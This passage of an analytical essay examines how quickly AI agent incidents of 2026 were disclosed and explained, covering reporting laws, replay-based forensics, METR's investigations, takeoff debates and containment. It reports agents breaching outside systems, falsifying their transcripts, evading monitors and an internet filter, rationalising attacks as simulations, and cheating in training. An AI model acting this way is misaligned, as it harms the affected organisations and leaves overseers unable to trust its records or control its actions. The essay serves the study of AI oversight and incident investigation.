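The missing cases probably matter more. The ledger includes an incident only after someone discloses it, so the slowest disclosures are missing, especially for recent months. Suppose half of all incidents are disclosed after 30 days and the other half after 300. Someone who counts only incidents from the last 90 days will find only the quick ones and report a median of 30 days. Anthropic's January breach would have been missing from any list made before September. The true median for the whole period, including incidents that will be disclosed later, is therefore probably longer than 70 days. Nobody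 can estimate the median for incidents that will never be disclosed.

METR, the nonprofit whose staff investigated the Hugging Face attack, keeps a separate catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. It scores each case by how far the agent overstepped and how hard it tried to hide this. In 25 cases the agent did both to some degree. In five, the agent took steps that might have fooled a user even on closer inspection, but no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased its own records.

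That last finding matters for every investigation that starts with an old transcript. Wijk and his co-investigators had already found that agents falsified parts of some transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. On 6 October METR warned that AI systems could begin to cover up their misbehaviour, and recommended that companies protect the tools that record it the way they protect their most important security systems.

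### What the reporting laws require

By autumn 2026, developers of the most capable AI models had reporting duties under the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, and similar duties under New York's RAISE Act were due to start on 1 January 2027. The AI Act requires these developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, sets the deadlines in days.

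| Rule | The clock starts when the developer | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | learns that its model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California, SB 53 | discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
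| New York, RAISE Act | learns of a critical safety incident | 72 hours |

Each of these deadlines starts when someone at the company learns of the incident. A company misses no deadline while a breach goes unnoticed in a transcript for seven months, and if it never searches its logs, it never has to report. Lawmakers could narrow this gap by requiring regular searches. If a company checked all its transcripts once a month, it would find an incident about 15 days after it happened, on average.

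The definitions also exclude most of the incidents in this period. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident usually involves death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. None of the breaches in the first table is known to have injured anyone. Whitford (2026), a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, identified the same problem on 7 August. *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* says the difficulty for US lawmakers is how to handle serious incidents in testing and training that pose no imminent catastrophic risk.

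If the deadlines had applied, the quick disclosures would have met most of them. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack a day after learning of it. Anthropic publicly disclosed its three breaches six days after finding them. That is well within California's limit, but it would have missed the EU code's five-day limit and New York's three-day limit unless Anthropic had told the regulators sooner.

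In California and New York, a developer has to send only a notice with the date, the reason the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and a short description in plain language. Under the EU code, a developer must also update its report at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must include a root cause analysis that covers the model outputs that led to the harm, the factors that produced them and any safeguards that failed.

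These reports go to officials, and the public may never see them. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law, although the state must publish an anonymised yearly summary. Even if the laws work as intended, they may not give another AI company the kind of prompt that led Anthropic to check its logs in July.

### Anthropic's second explanation

The EU code allows 60 days for a causal account, which looks reasonable given Anthropic's experience. In its 30 July announcement, the company judged that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how far a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend), arguing that Claude had been told it was in a simulation and believed this. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions.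 The full analysis followed on 9 September, 41 days after the first account.

Anthropic admitted in September that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. Its staff had since tried several other methods, of which the most informative was to replay the incidents:

1. They took the saved transcript and stopped it at a chosen point, such as just before an attack.
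2. They let the model continue from there many times and counted how often it attacked.
3. They changed the evidence in front of the model, for instance by making it clearer that the target was real, and counted again.

Investigators can test by experiment what would have happened otherwise in an AI incident, provided that the developer has kept both the transcript and the model. Investigators of the flash crash could not rerun the afternoon of 6 May 2010 without Sarao's orders to see whether prices still collapsed.

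The replays changed the account of all three models. Mythos 5, which had uploaded the package to PyPI, had insisted that it was in a simulation. When the researchers made it clearer that it was not, it acknowledged more possible harm but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, which suggests the model in the incident had been explaining away what it saw.

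An unreleased research model had looked best in July because it stopped on its own after identifying its target as real. Anthropic had cautiously suggested then that more advanced models might respond better. But in most of the replays the research model kept attacking, so the original outcome may have been luck. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

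Similar replays of the AISI incident gave more precise numbers. When researchers edited the model's notes before the attack to warn that it could hurt real people, the chance that the model would start the attack fell from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers inserted explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. According to Infobae, Anthropic attributes this to the model's own progress notes, which led it to conclude that it had already settled the question. The results came out on 23 October, 87 days after the test ended.

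Replays have limits because a model that continues from a saved transcript is not acting on the world. Anthropic pointed out that when a model in a replay claims to be in a simulation, it is right. The company also searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. By September it could describe how the models had gone wrong much better than in July, but it could not explain what had made them that way.

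Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have caught the incidents. They missed the PyPI case because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. GPT-5.6 Sol had made a similar mistake at OpenAI when it adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it was analysing.

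Model forensics is the study of how to establish the cause of a model's bad behaviour. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an Alignment Forum post by researchers in the field, argues that a harmful action alone doesn't show that a model was misaligned, and that closer study of past cases has largely found innocent explanations. Anthropic's investigation instead moved from a fairly innocent explanation to a worse one. A company that has to publish quickly may therefore judge its model too harshly or too leniently, and readers can't easily tell which from the first account.

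### METR's proposals

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, METR published proposals for investigating such incidents. It wanted AI companies to log them systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigation or at least reviewing it thoroughly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the questions that METR thought an investigation should answer:

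- Which models took part, under what conditions, and with which safeguards switched on?
- How did the agents' reasoning change during the incident? Did they deceive people or cooperate with each other, and would they have done something worse in other circumstances?
- Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour, and did it appear suddenly?
- Would the developer's planned remedies deal with the cause?

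To answer these questions, outsiders would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggested retraining experiments, in which researchers leave out part of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months and proposed narrower early investigations to give the public the basic facts sooner.

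OpenAI gave METR's investigators access the day after the proposals came out, but much less than METR had asked for. The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack or study its training.

Anthropic took longer to reach an agreement but offered more. It was in talks with METR on 30 July and announced a signed agreement on 9 September. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR's staff. The first term is eight weeks, but the two sides can extend it, and Anthropic promised METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. METR will also examine the January incident, which Anthropic had studied less closely, partly because the model was an early version of an older one, trained on a very different mix of tasks. The later an incident is found, the less its explanation may apply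 to the models then in use.

If the eight weeks began on the day of the announcement, they ended on 4 November. As of 23 November, METR's list of posts included no report on the Anthropic incidents. This is weak evidence that the work was unfinished, because the list also omits METR's published report on Hugging Face. In the meantime, METR had reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August risk report. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research had also spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring of agents and found several new weaknesses.

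Both investigations depend on the company's consent, and a few people at one nonprofit, METR, are doing much of the work. METR also tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, which gives its staff useful experience but also a reason to stay on good terms with both companies. In August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, partly to investigate incidents, so limited access is more likely to constrain its investigations than limited money.

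### Calls for an official investigator

People who want an investigator that doesn't need an invitation often cite the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States. About ten years ago, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board modeled on it. The NTSB is independent of the agency that regulates airlines. It can subpoena evidence and make recommendations, but it can't fine anyone. Manufacturers and airlines take part in its investigations because they know the equipment, but the board writes the conclusions. It usually publishes the basic facts within about a month and a full report after a year or two.

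If an AI board had held these powers, OpenAI could not have set the period that outsiders were allowed to study or limited how much they quoted from the agents' reasoning. A single investigator might also have noticed sooner that Irregular had run the tests behind the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google. The companies reported those incidents one at a time over seven weeks, and the last did so under pressure from a newspaper.

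Long investigations suit aircraft better than AI models. An airliner type may fly for decades, so finding a cause after two years still protects passengers. By the time Anthropic published its September analysis, it had tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in a simulated version of the PyPI incident. The newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. A two-year investigation of Mythos 5 would mostly explain a model that had since been replaced several times. Investigators would also need the company's computers and staff to run the model, so full independence would be hard to achieve.

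Congress had gone no further than its own inquiries that autumn. Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI that a Senate subcommittee planned to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and sent the company 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on 30 September about the attack and how to anticipate similar ones. IAPP thought Congress had only a remote chance of passing any AI safety law before the November elections.

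## Whether an AI warning can be understood before the next event

Even an investigator with every power of an air accident board would need time, and another failure might happen before the investigation was finished. The table compares how long it took to explain the main cases. The ratio uses the lag to the causal account, except for the worms, where it uses the lag to the timeline.

| Failure | Event duration | Lag to timeline | Lag to causal account | Lag to attribution | Ratio |
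|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, 2001 | 14 hours | 4–5 days | none (explained before the main outbreak) | no author known | 7–9 |
| Slammer, 2003 | 10 minutes | 6–7 days | 6–7 days | no author known | about 950 |
| Witty, 2004 | 75 minutes | at most 5½ months | at most 5½ months | no author known | at most 3,150 |
| Flash crash, 2010 | 20 minutes | 12 days | 147 days | 1,811 days (Sarao) | about 10,600 |
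| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 minutes | at most 441 days | 441 days | 1 day | about 14,100 |
| Treasury swing, 2014 | 12 minutes | at most 271 days | 271 days | no single cause found | about 32,500 |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 78 minutes | at most 20 hours | 18 days | at most 14 hours | 340 |
| Anthropic's three breaches, from April 2026 | unclear | 91–120 days | 132–161 days | 91–120 days | – |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | 5.6 days | 14 days | 44 days | 8 days | 7.9 |
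| UK test of Mythos 5, July 2026 | 3–4 days | 7 days | 87 days | 7 days | 22–29 |

The lags for Anthropic's breaches are counted from April, when the earliest breach happened. The time to a causal account varies much less than the ratios do. The AI cases of 2026 took longer to explain than CrowdStrike's outage but mostly less time than the failures in financial markets.

### The chance that the next event comes first

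Suppose that comparable events arrive independently at an average rate of r a day, and that an explanation takes L days. On average, r × L events arrive before the explanation does. To find the chance of at least one, divide the L days into n short stretches. Each stretch has a chance of about rL ÷ n of containing an event, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − rL ÷ n)^n. As n grows, this approaches e^(−rL), which gives

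chance of at least one event before the explanation = 1 − e^(−rL)

The next table shows this calculation for three lags: the 44 days before the causal accounts of the Hugging Face attack, the 70-day median in Manifold's ledger of agent incidents, and the 147 days before the joint report on the flash crash.

| Average rate of comparable events | 44 days | 70 days | 147 days | Longest lag that keeps the chance under 10% |
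|---|---|---|---|---|
| One a year | 11% | 17% | 33% | 38 days |
| One every three months | 38% | 54% | 80% | 10 days |
| One a month | 76% | 90% | 99% | 3 days |

The 70-day column is too optimistic, because Manifold measured the time to disclosure, which usually came without a full explanation.

Whether a warning can be understood before the next event depends mainly on r, the rate of comparable incidents, and so on what counts as comparable. Manifold recorded 59 incidents over 15 months, or about one every eight days, so five or six more would happen during a 44-day investigation. For an attack on the scale of July's, the rate must be much lower. None of the incidents that companies disclosed over the next 133 days, to 23 November, seems to have involved hundreds of agents attacking one outside organisation. If such attacks happened once a month on average, the chance of a gap that long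 would be about 1%. At one every three months it would be 23%, and at one a year 69%. But half of all incidents in the ledger took more than 70 days to become public, so the last ten weeks of the gap are weak evidence that no such attack happened.

AI systems also improve while people investigate a failure. METR measures this improvement by the length of the tasks a model can complete with 50% reliability, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the doubling time of this length at roughly four months. At that pace, if a model could handle four-hour tasks when a failure happened, its successors could handle tasks of about five, six and nine hours when the three explanations appeared 44, 70 and 147 days later. These are mostly software tasks, and the ability to do damage may grow faster or slower.

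### Where the model goes wrong

Real incidents come in bursts. Suppose a year's twelve events all fall within one month. A 44-day investigation that started on a random date would overlap with that month only about 20% of the time, compared with the 76% in the table. But investigations start after an event, so this one would start during the burst, when the next event is only days away. The model's estimate is therefore too high for a random moment and too low just after a failure.

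In late September, Parekh (2026) wrote in the technology newsletter *AI* that AI incidents had gone from a trickle to a flood. Companies found some of these incidents by searching old records, so the increase partly reflected the discovery of earlier incidents.

Events also share causes, although the model treats them as independent. Explaining one failure well may prevent several others, and a bad repair may cause a new one. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true*, the company suspected the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist prompt injections, instructions an attacker hides in text a model reads. The company was still uncertain weeks after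 the event.

The events also differ enormously in severity. Mills (2026) wrote in *Scoop*, an Axios report, that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. At that rate, the model gives a 100% chance of another incident before one is explained, which is true but uninformative. If instead events with ten times the harm are ten times rarer, and ordinary breaches happen once a month, then a breach ten times as harmful happens about every ten months and has a 13% chance of happening within 44 days.

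The rate of events may rise as agents become more capable and more numerous. If it doubled every four months, as task length does, 44 days would bring as many events as 50 days at the starting rate, and 147 days would bring as many as 230. A rising rate would therefore increase the number of events much more during a slow investigation than during a quick one.

### What sudden and gradual takeoff imply for warnings

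In late 2008, long before there were AI incidents to investigate, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this interval on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought an AI good at designing AI could improve itself, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next. It might then go from below human ability to far above it in weeks or even hours. If so, the time between the last survivable warning and a system nobody could control might be shorter than the week it took to explain Slammer. Developers would have to get safety right beforehand, because people could not learn from one event in time for the next.

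Hanson replied that useful abilities come from many separate pieces of knowledge, which many firms develop and trade. He thought a single project was unlikely to leap ahead of everyone else. On his view, failures of many sizes would happen at many firms, and customers and rivals would see them. People would then have more failures to learn from, but not necessarily much time to do so, since he also thought the whole economy might one day double within weeks.

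Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly less capable one, and people will already be using it. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Four years is long enough for 33 consecutive 44-day investigations. A 147-day investigation would take up 10% of the four years, but 40% of the later one-year doubling.

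A gradual takeoff probably produces more warnings, so r is higher. The formula makes this look bad, but it may be good if each event is only slightly worse than the one before. What matters then is how much AI systems improve between events. With task length doubling every four months, two events three months apart are separated by about 68% growth, and two events a year apart by eightfold growth. **A long quiet period is therefore not reassuring if development continues at full speed, because the next event may involve far more capable systems.**

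Yudkowsky doubted that people would respond to a warning even if they had one. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he argued that a fire alarm works because it makes everyone aware that everyone else knows about the fire, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He did not expect any event to create that shared awareness about AI.

### July 2026 as a warning

The Hugging Face attack came closer to being such an alarm than any earlier AI incident. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for the company and the world, according to AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*. The Effective Altruism Forum post *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* expressed hope that it might jolt politicians into action. Digital Spirits' newsletter post *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argued that little about the hack was new and that the interesting question was why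 this one had got through to people.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that the incident might be the clearest warning of its kind people ever get. The agents were capable enough to run a long and complicated scheme but made hardly any effort to hide it from humans. She expects later agents to pay more attention to the people watching them. One possible reason is that companies may train them on human judgments of their work. Such agents might set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, use its computers and corrupt the training of later models without affecting any outsider who would raise the alarm. Investigators might then have to work from records the agents had altered.

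The host, Dwarkesh Patel, added that the public learned of the scheme only because part of it hit another company. He thought agents at other AI companies might have done the same without an outside victim to notice.

The report by Cotra's own team contains a good reply to her. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had secretly rewritten their records on a large scale. They found only small, obvious tests, and would have expected some moderately severe cases if large-scale rewriting had happened. By the same reasoning, clumsy attempts to deceive investigators should appear before skilful ones. If companies keep looking, they should find more warnings, even if less dramatic ones.

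The clumsy phase could be short. In July, over a dozen agents worked on ways to fake the commands shown in their transcripts. Within about five days, they went from a partial technique to one that could disguise any command. Progress was gradual, as Christiano would expect, but the agents finished long before any human investigator knew about it.

People can also see a warning where there isn't one. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. The US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that an unnamed technology contact suspected superintelligence, though Mullin was 98% certain the outages were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators traced the aviation failure to a router installation, while JPMorgan found a software bug and Microsoft found a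 shortage of network capacity. A slow explanation is harmful here too, because people may act on the wrong danger.

### The case that explanations come too late

Jackson and Ford (2026) argued in the Transformer newsletter article *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that people must understand such incidents fast enough to stop them happening again. They pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were about to release new models while basic questions about July remained open.

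The best evidence that explanations arrive too late comes from the six days after Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. Cotra, who knew about this period only from OpenAI's report, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that agents running on a different model had found the earlier group's messages and built on them. They managed to replace the programs they were supposed to attack with easier versions, which the first group had tried and failed to do. If this counts as a separate event, there was no interval between the two events. People needed 44 days to learn from the earlier agents, while the later agents did so in less than a week.

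People also keep repeating old explanations after a correction. In their August report, the outside investigators rejected the idea that the agents had mainly wanted the test's answers. Jackson and Ford's article, published the next day and largely about that investigation, still gave this as the motive, as did the Hindustan Times in November. An explanation therefore takes longer to reach people than any lag shown in the table.

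People can act on much less than a full explanation, as Anthropic did when OpenAI's first announcement prompted it to search its own records. A timely explanation also doesn't guarantee that people will act. Most owners left their servers unrepaired until Code Red came back on the date eEye had predicted.

### Containment without a cause

Stopping agents after a failure gives people time to explain it, but they still need the explanation. The trading pauses of June 2010 support containing failures first and working out the causes afterwards, while OpenAI's repair of July 2026, which agents got past within two days, counts against that approach. Cotra told Axios that relying only on better-secured test environments was a "losing battle", because agents would be much more capable in six months and would look for holes as long as they had the same motives (Axios' *AI's agent containment problem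 is getting harder*). The equivalent of a trading pause would be to stop every agent whenever one reaches a forbidden system, which would also need no theory of why the agent did it. But a market can safely reopen after five minutes, once buyers have returned, whereas an agent that restarts with the same motives will try again.

A repair that ignores the cause may make the next event harder to detect. Cotra described a company that uses software to catch models cheating in training and discards the runs that the software flags. If a model cheats in 1,000 runs and the software catches 900, the company still trains on the other 100, which rewards the model for cheating in ways the software misses. She would prefer companies to fix or remove the tasks that encourage cheating, and perhaps return to a version of the model from before the problem.

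Containment can also make evidence inaccessible. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack, and not even its own researchers could use it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in Congress that the shutdown was permanent, according to notes reproduced in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. The shutdown removes one source of danger, but it also prevents investigators from replaying the attack on the model. Anthropic overturned its first explanation of its own incidents largely by replaying them on the models involved. Cotra thinks researchers should be able to study OpenAI's model under much tighter security.

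### How far AI investigators can close the gap

Investigators can also reduce the lag by using AI. Hugging Face's agents organised the attacker's log in hours, and the outside investigators could not have read 1,300 transcripts without GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI raised the investigators' processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then 400 million. Reading 1.3 billion tokens once would take about half an hour at the lowest limit and about three minutes at the highest.

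But the outsiders worked on site for only six of the 44 days. Even if AI had done all of that work instantly, the lag would have fallen only to 38 days. With one comparable event every three months on average, the chance of another happening during the lag would drop from 38% to 34%.

AI analysts also make mistakes that are hard to catch. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol search for transcripts in which agents had faked their commands. It found 96 but missed some clear cases, including faking by the agent that had started the message board. Estimates of the share of agents that had shown interest in tampering with their records were about 20% under strict criteria and about 50% under looser ones. Getting a wrong causal account within a day could be worse than having none if people base repairs on it.

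Deception is a bigger worry than error because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. Cotra expects the problem to get worse if future agents reason in a form that people can't read. Investigators would then have to ask one AI what another had been thinking, with no way to check the answer.

The outside investigators' best safeguard was tracing a random sample of messages, because people could check each match. Investigators could also hide some known incidents in the records and count how many the AI analyst reports. They could give the same records to models from several companies. Both checks would give some measure of the error rate, which Hugging Face's rapid analysis lacked, but neither would catch an analyst that recognised the planted incidents.

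### Shortening the lag

In the formula, halving L has the same effect as halving r, so investigating twice as fast would help as much as having half as many incidents. In the Hugging Face case, outside investigators could have saved the 16 days before their first visit if they had already been working at OpenAI, and the lag would have been 28 days. If they had received the full set of transcripts on the first day and needed no more than the same six days on site, the lag would have been about 16 days, including ten for writing and review. With one comparable event every three months, these changes would lower the chance of another arriving first from 38% to 26% and then to 16%.

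Most of the gain therefore comes from access to existing records, but the number of investigators also matters. If serious incidents happened once a month and one team needed 44 days for each, the team would have explained about eight of the 12 after a year. It would have a backlog of 163 days of work, which would keep growing. Patel thought it absurd that three people had done such an important investigation in six days.

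OpenAI has since made outside access more regular. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, the last two of which are companies that study the behaviour and inner workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may see unreleased models, training data, source code and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. In August, METR's investigators were not allowed to examine how training had produced the July behaviour.

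According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports but may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the scheme falls short of Altman's September pledge to give outsiders the same access as employees.

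Four months is also long enough for task length to double. If Apollo publishes only at the end, its findings may concern models that OpenAI has already replaced. Assessors already inside the company could start on a new incident the same day, but the published terms concern planned assessments and don't commit OpenAI to letting the assessors investigate the next failure.

### Lengthening the interval

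The other remedy is to make comparable events rarer or to slow the growth in what AI systems can do between them. Removing impossible tasks from training and testing would probably reduce incidents without slowing progress much. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be broken into in the intended way, and agents facing those tasks did most of the cheating. Cotra recommends steps like removing these tasks but doesn't think they would be enough.

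Calls for slower development grew after the August reports, including one from employees of AI companies in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within six to 12 months a swarm with similar motives could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. If he is right, there is time for four to eight back-to-back investigations as long as the one into the Hugging Face attack. But by then the systems would be about three to eight times as capable, measured by task length.

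If the industry slowed down enough for task length to double every eight months instead of every four, tasks would lengthen by 13% instead of 28% over a 44-day investigation. Cutting the investigation to 22 days at today's pace would have the same effect, so the two remedies can partly replace each other. Slower growth also helps before anyone has noticed an incident, which is when most of the delays that came to light in autumn 2026 occurred.

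On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It resumed two days after the causal accounts came out, which is roughly what the argument for pausing recommends. But 23 days later, on 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a filter that was supposed to keep it off the internet, and OpenAI paused training on its most capable models again. The September incident was far smaller than July's and the company caught it quickly, but it shows that neither the explanation nor the new safeguards had removed the behaviour.

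A pause by one company also leaves other companies' agents running. If serious events happened every three months on average across the industry and OpenAI's models caused a quarter of them, stopping those models for a full 44 days would lower the chance of another event in that time only from 38% to 30%. Jackson and Ford criticised Anthropic in August for not responding to OpenAI's pause. Altman, asked in Congress about slowing down, avoided the word "deceleration" but said that companies needed to "pace" AI as models became more capable. Cotra told Axios that the problem required rules that everyone agreed on and that were enforced equally.

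Many of the year's breaches happened during cybersecurity tests, so pausing those tests would probably cut the number of incidents immediately. Cotra opposes this because companies would then know less about what their models can do. They would also get fewer warnings while the models continued to improve.
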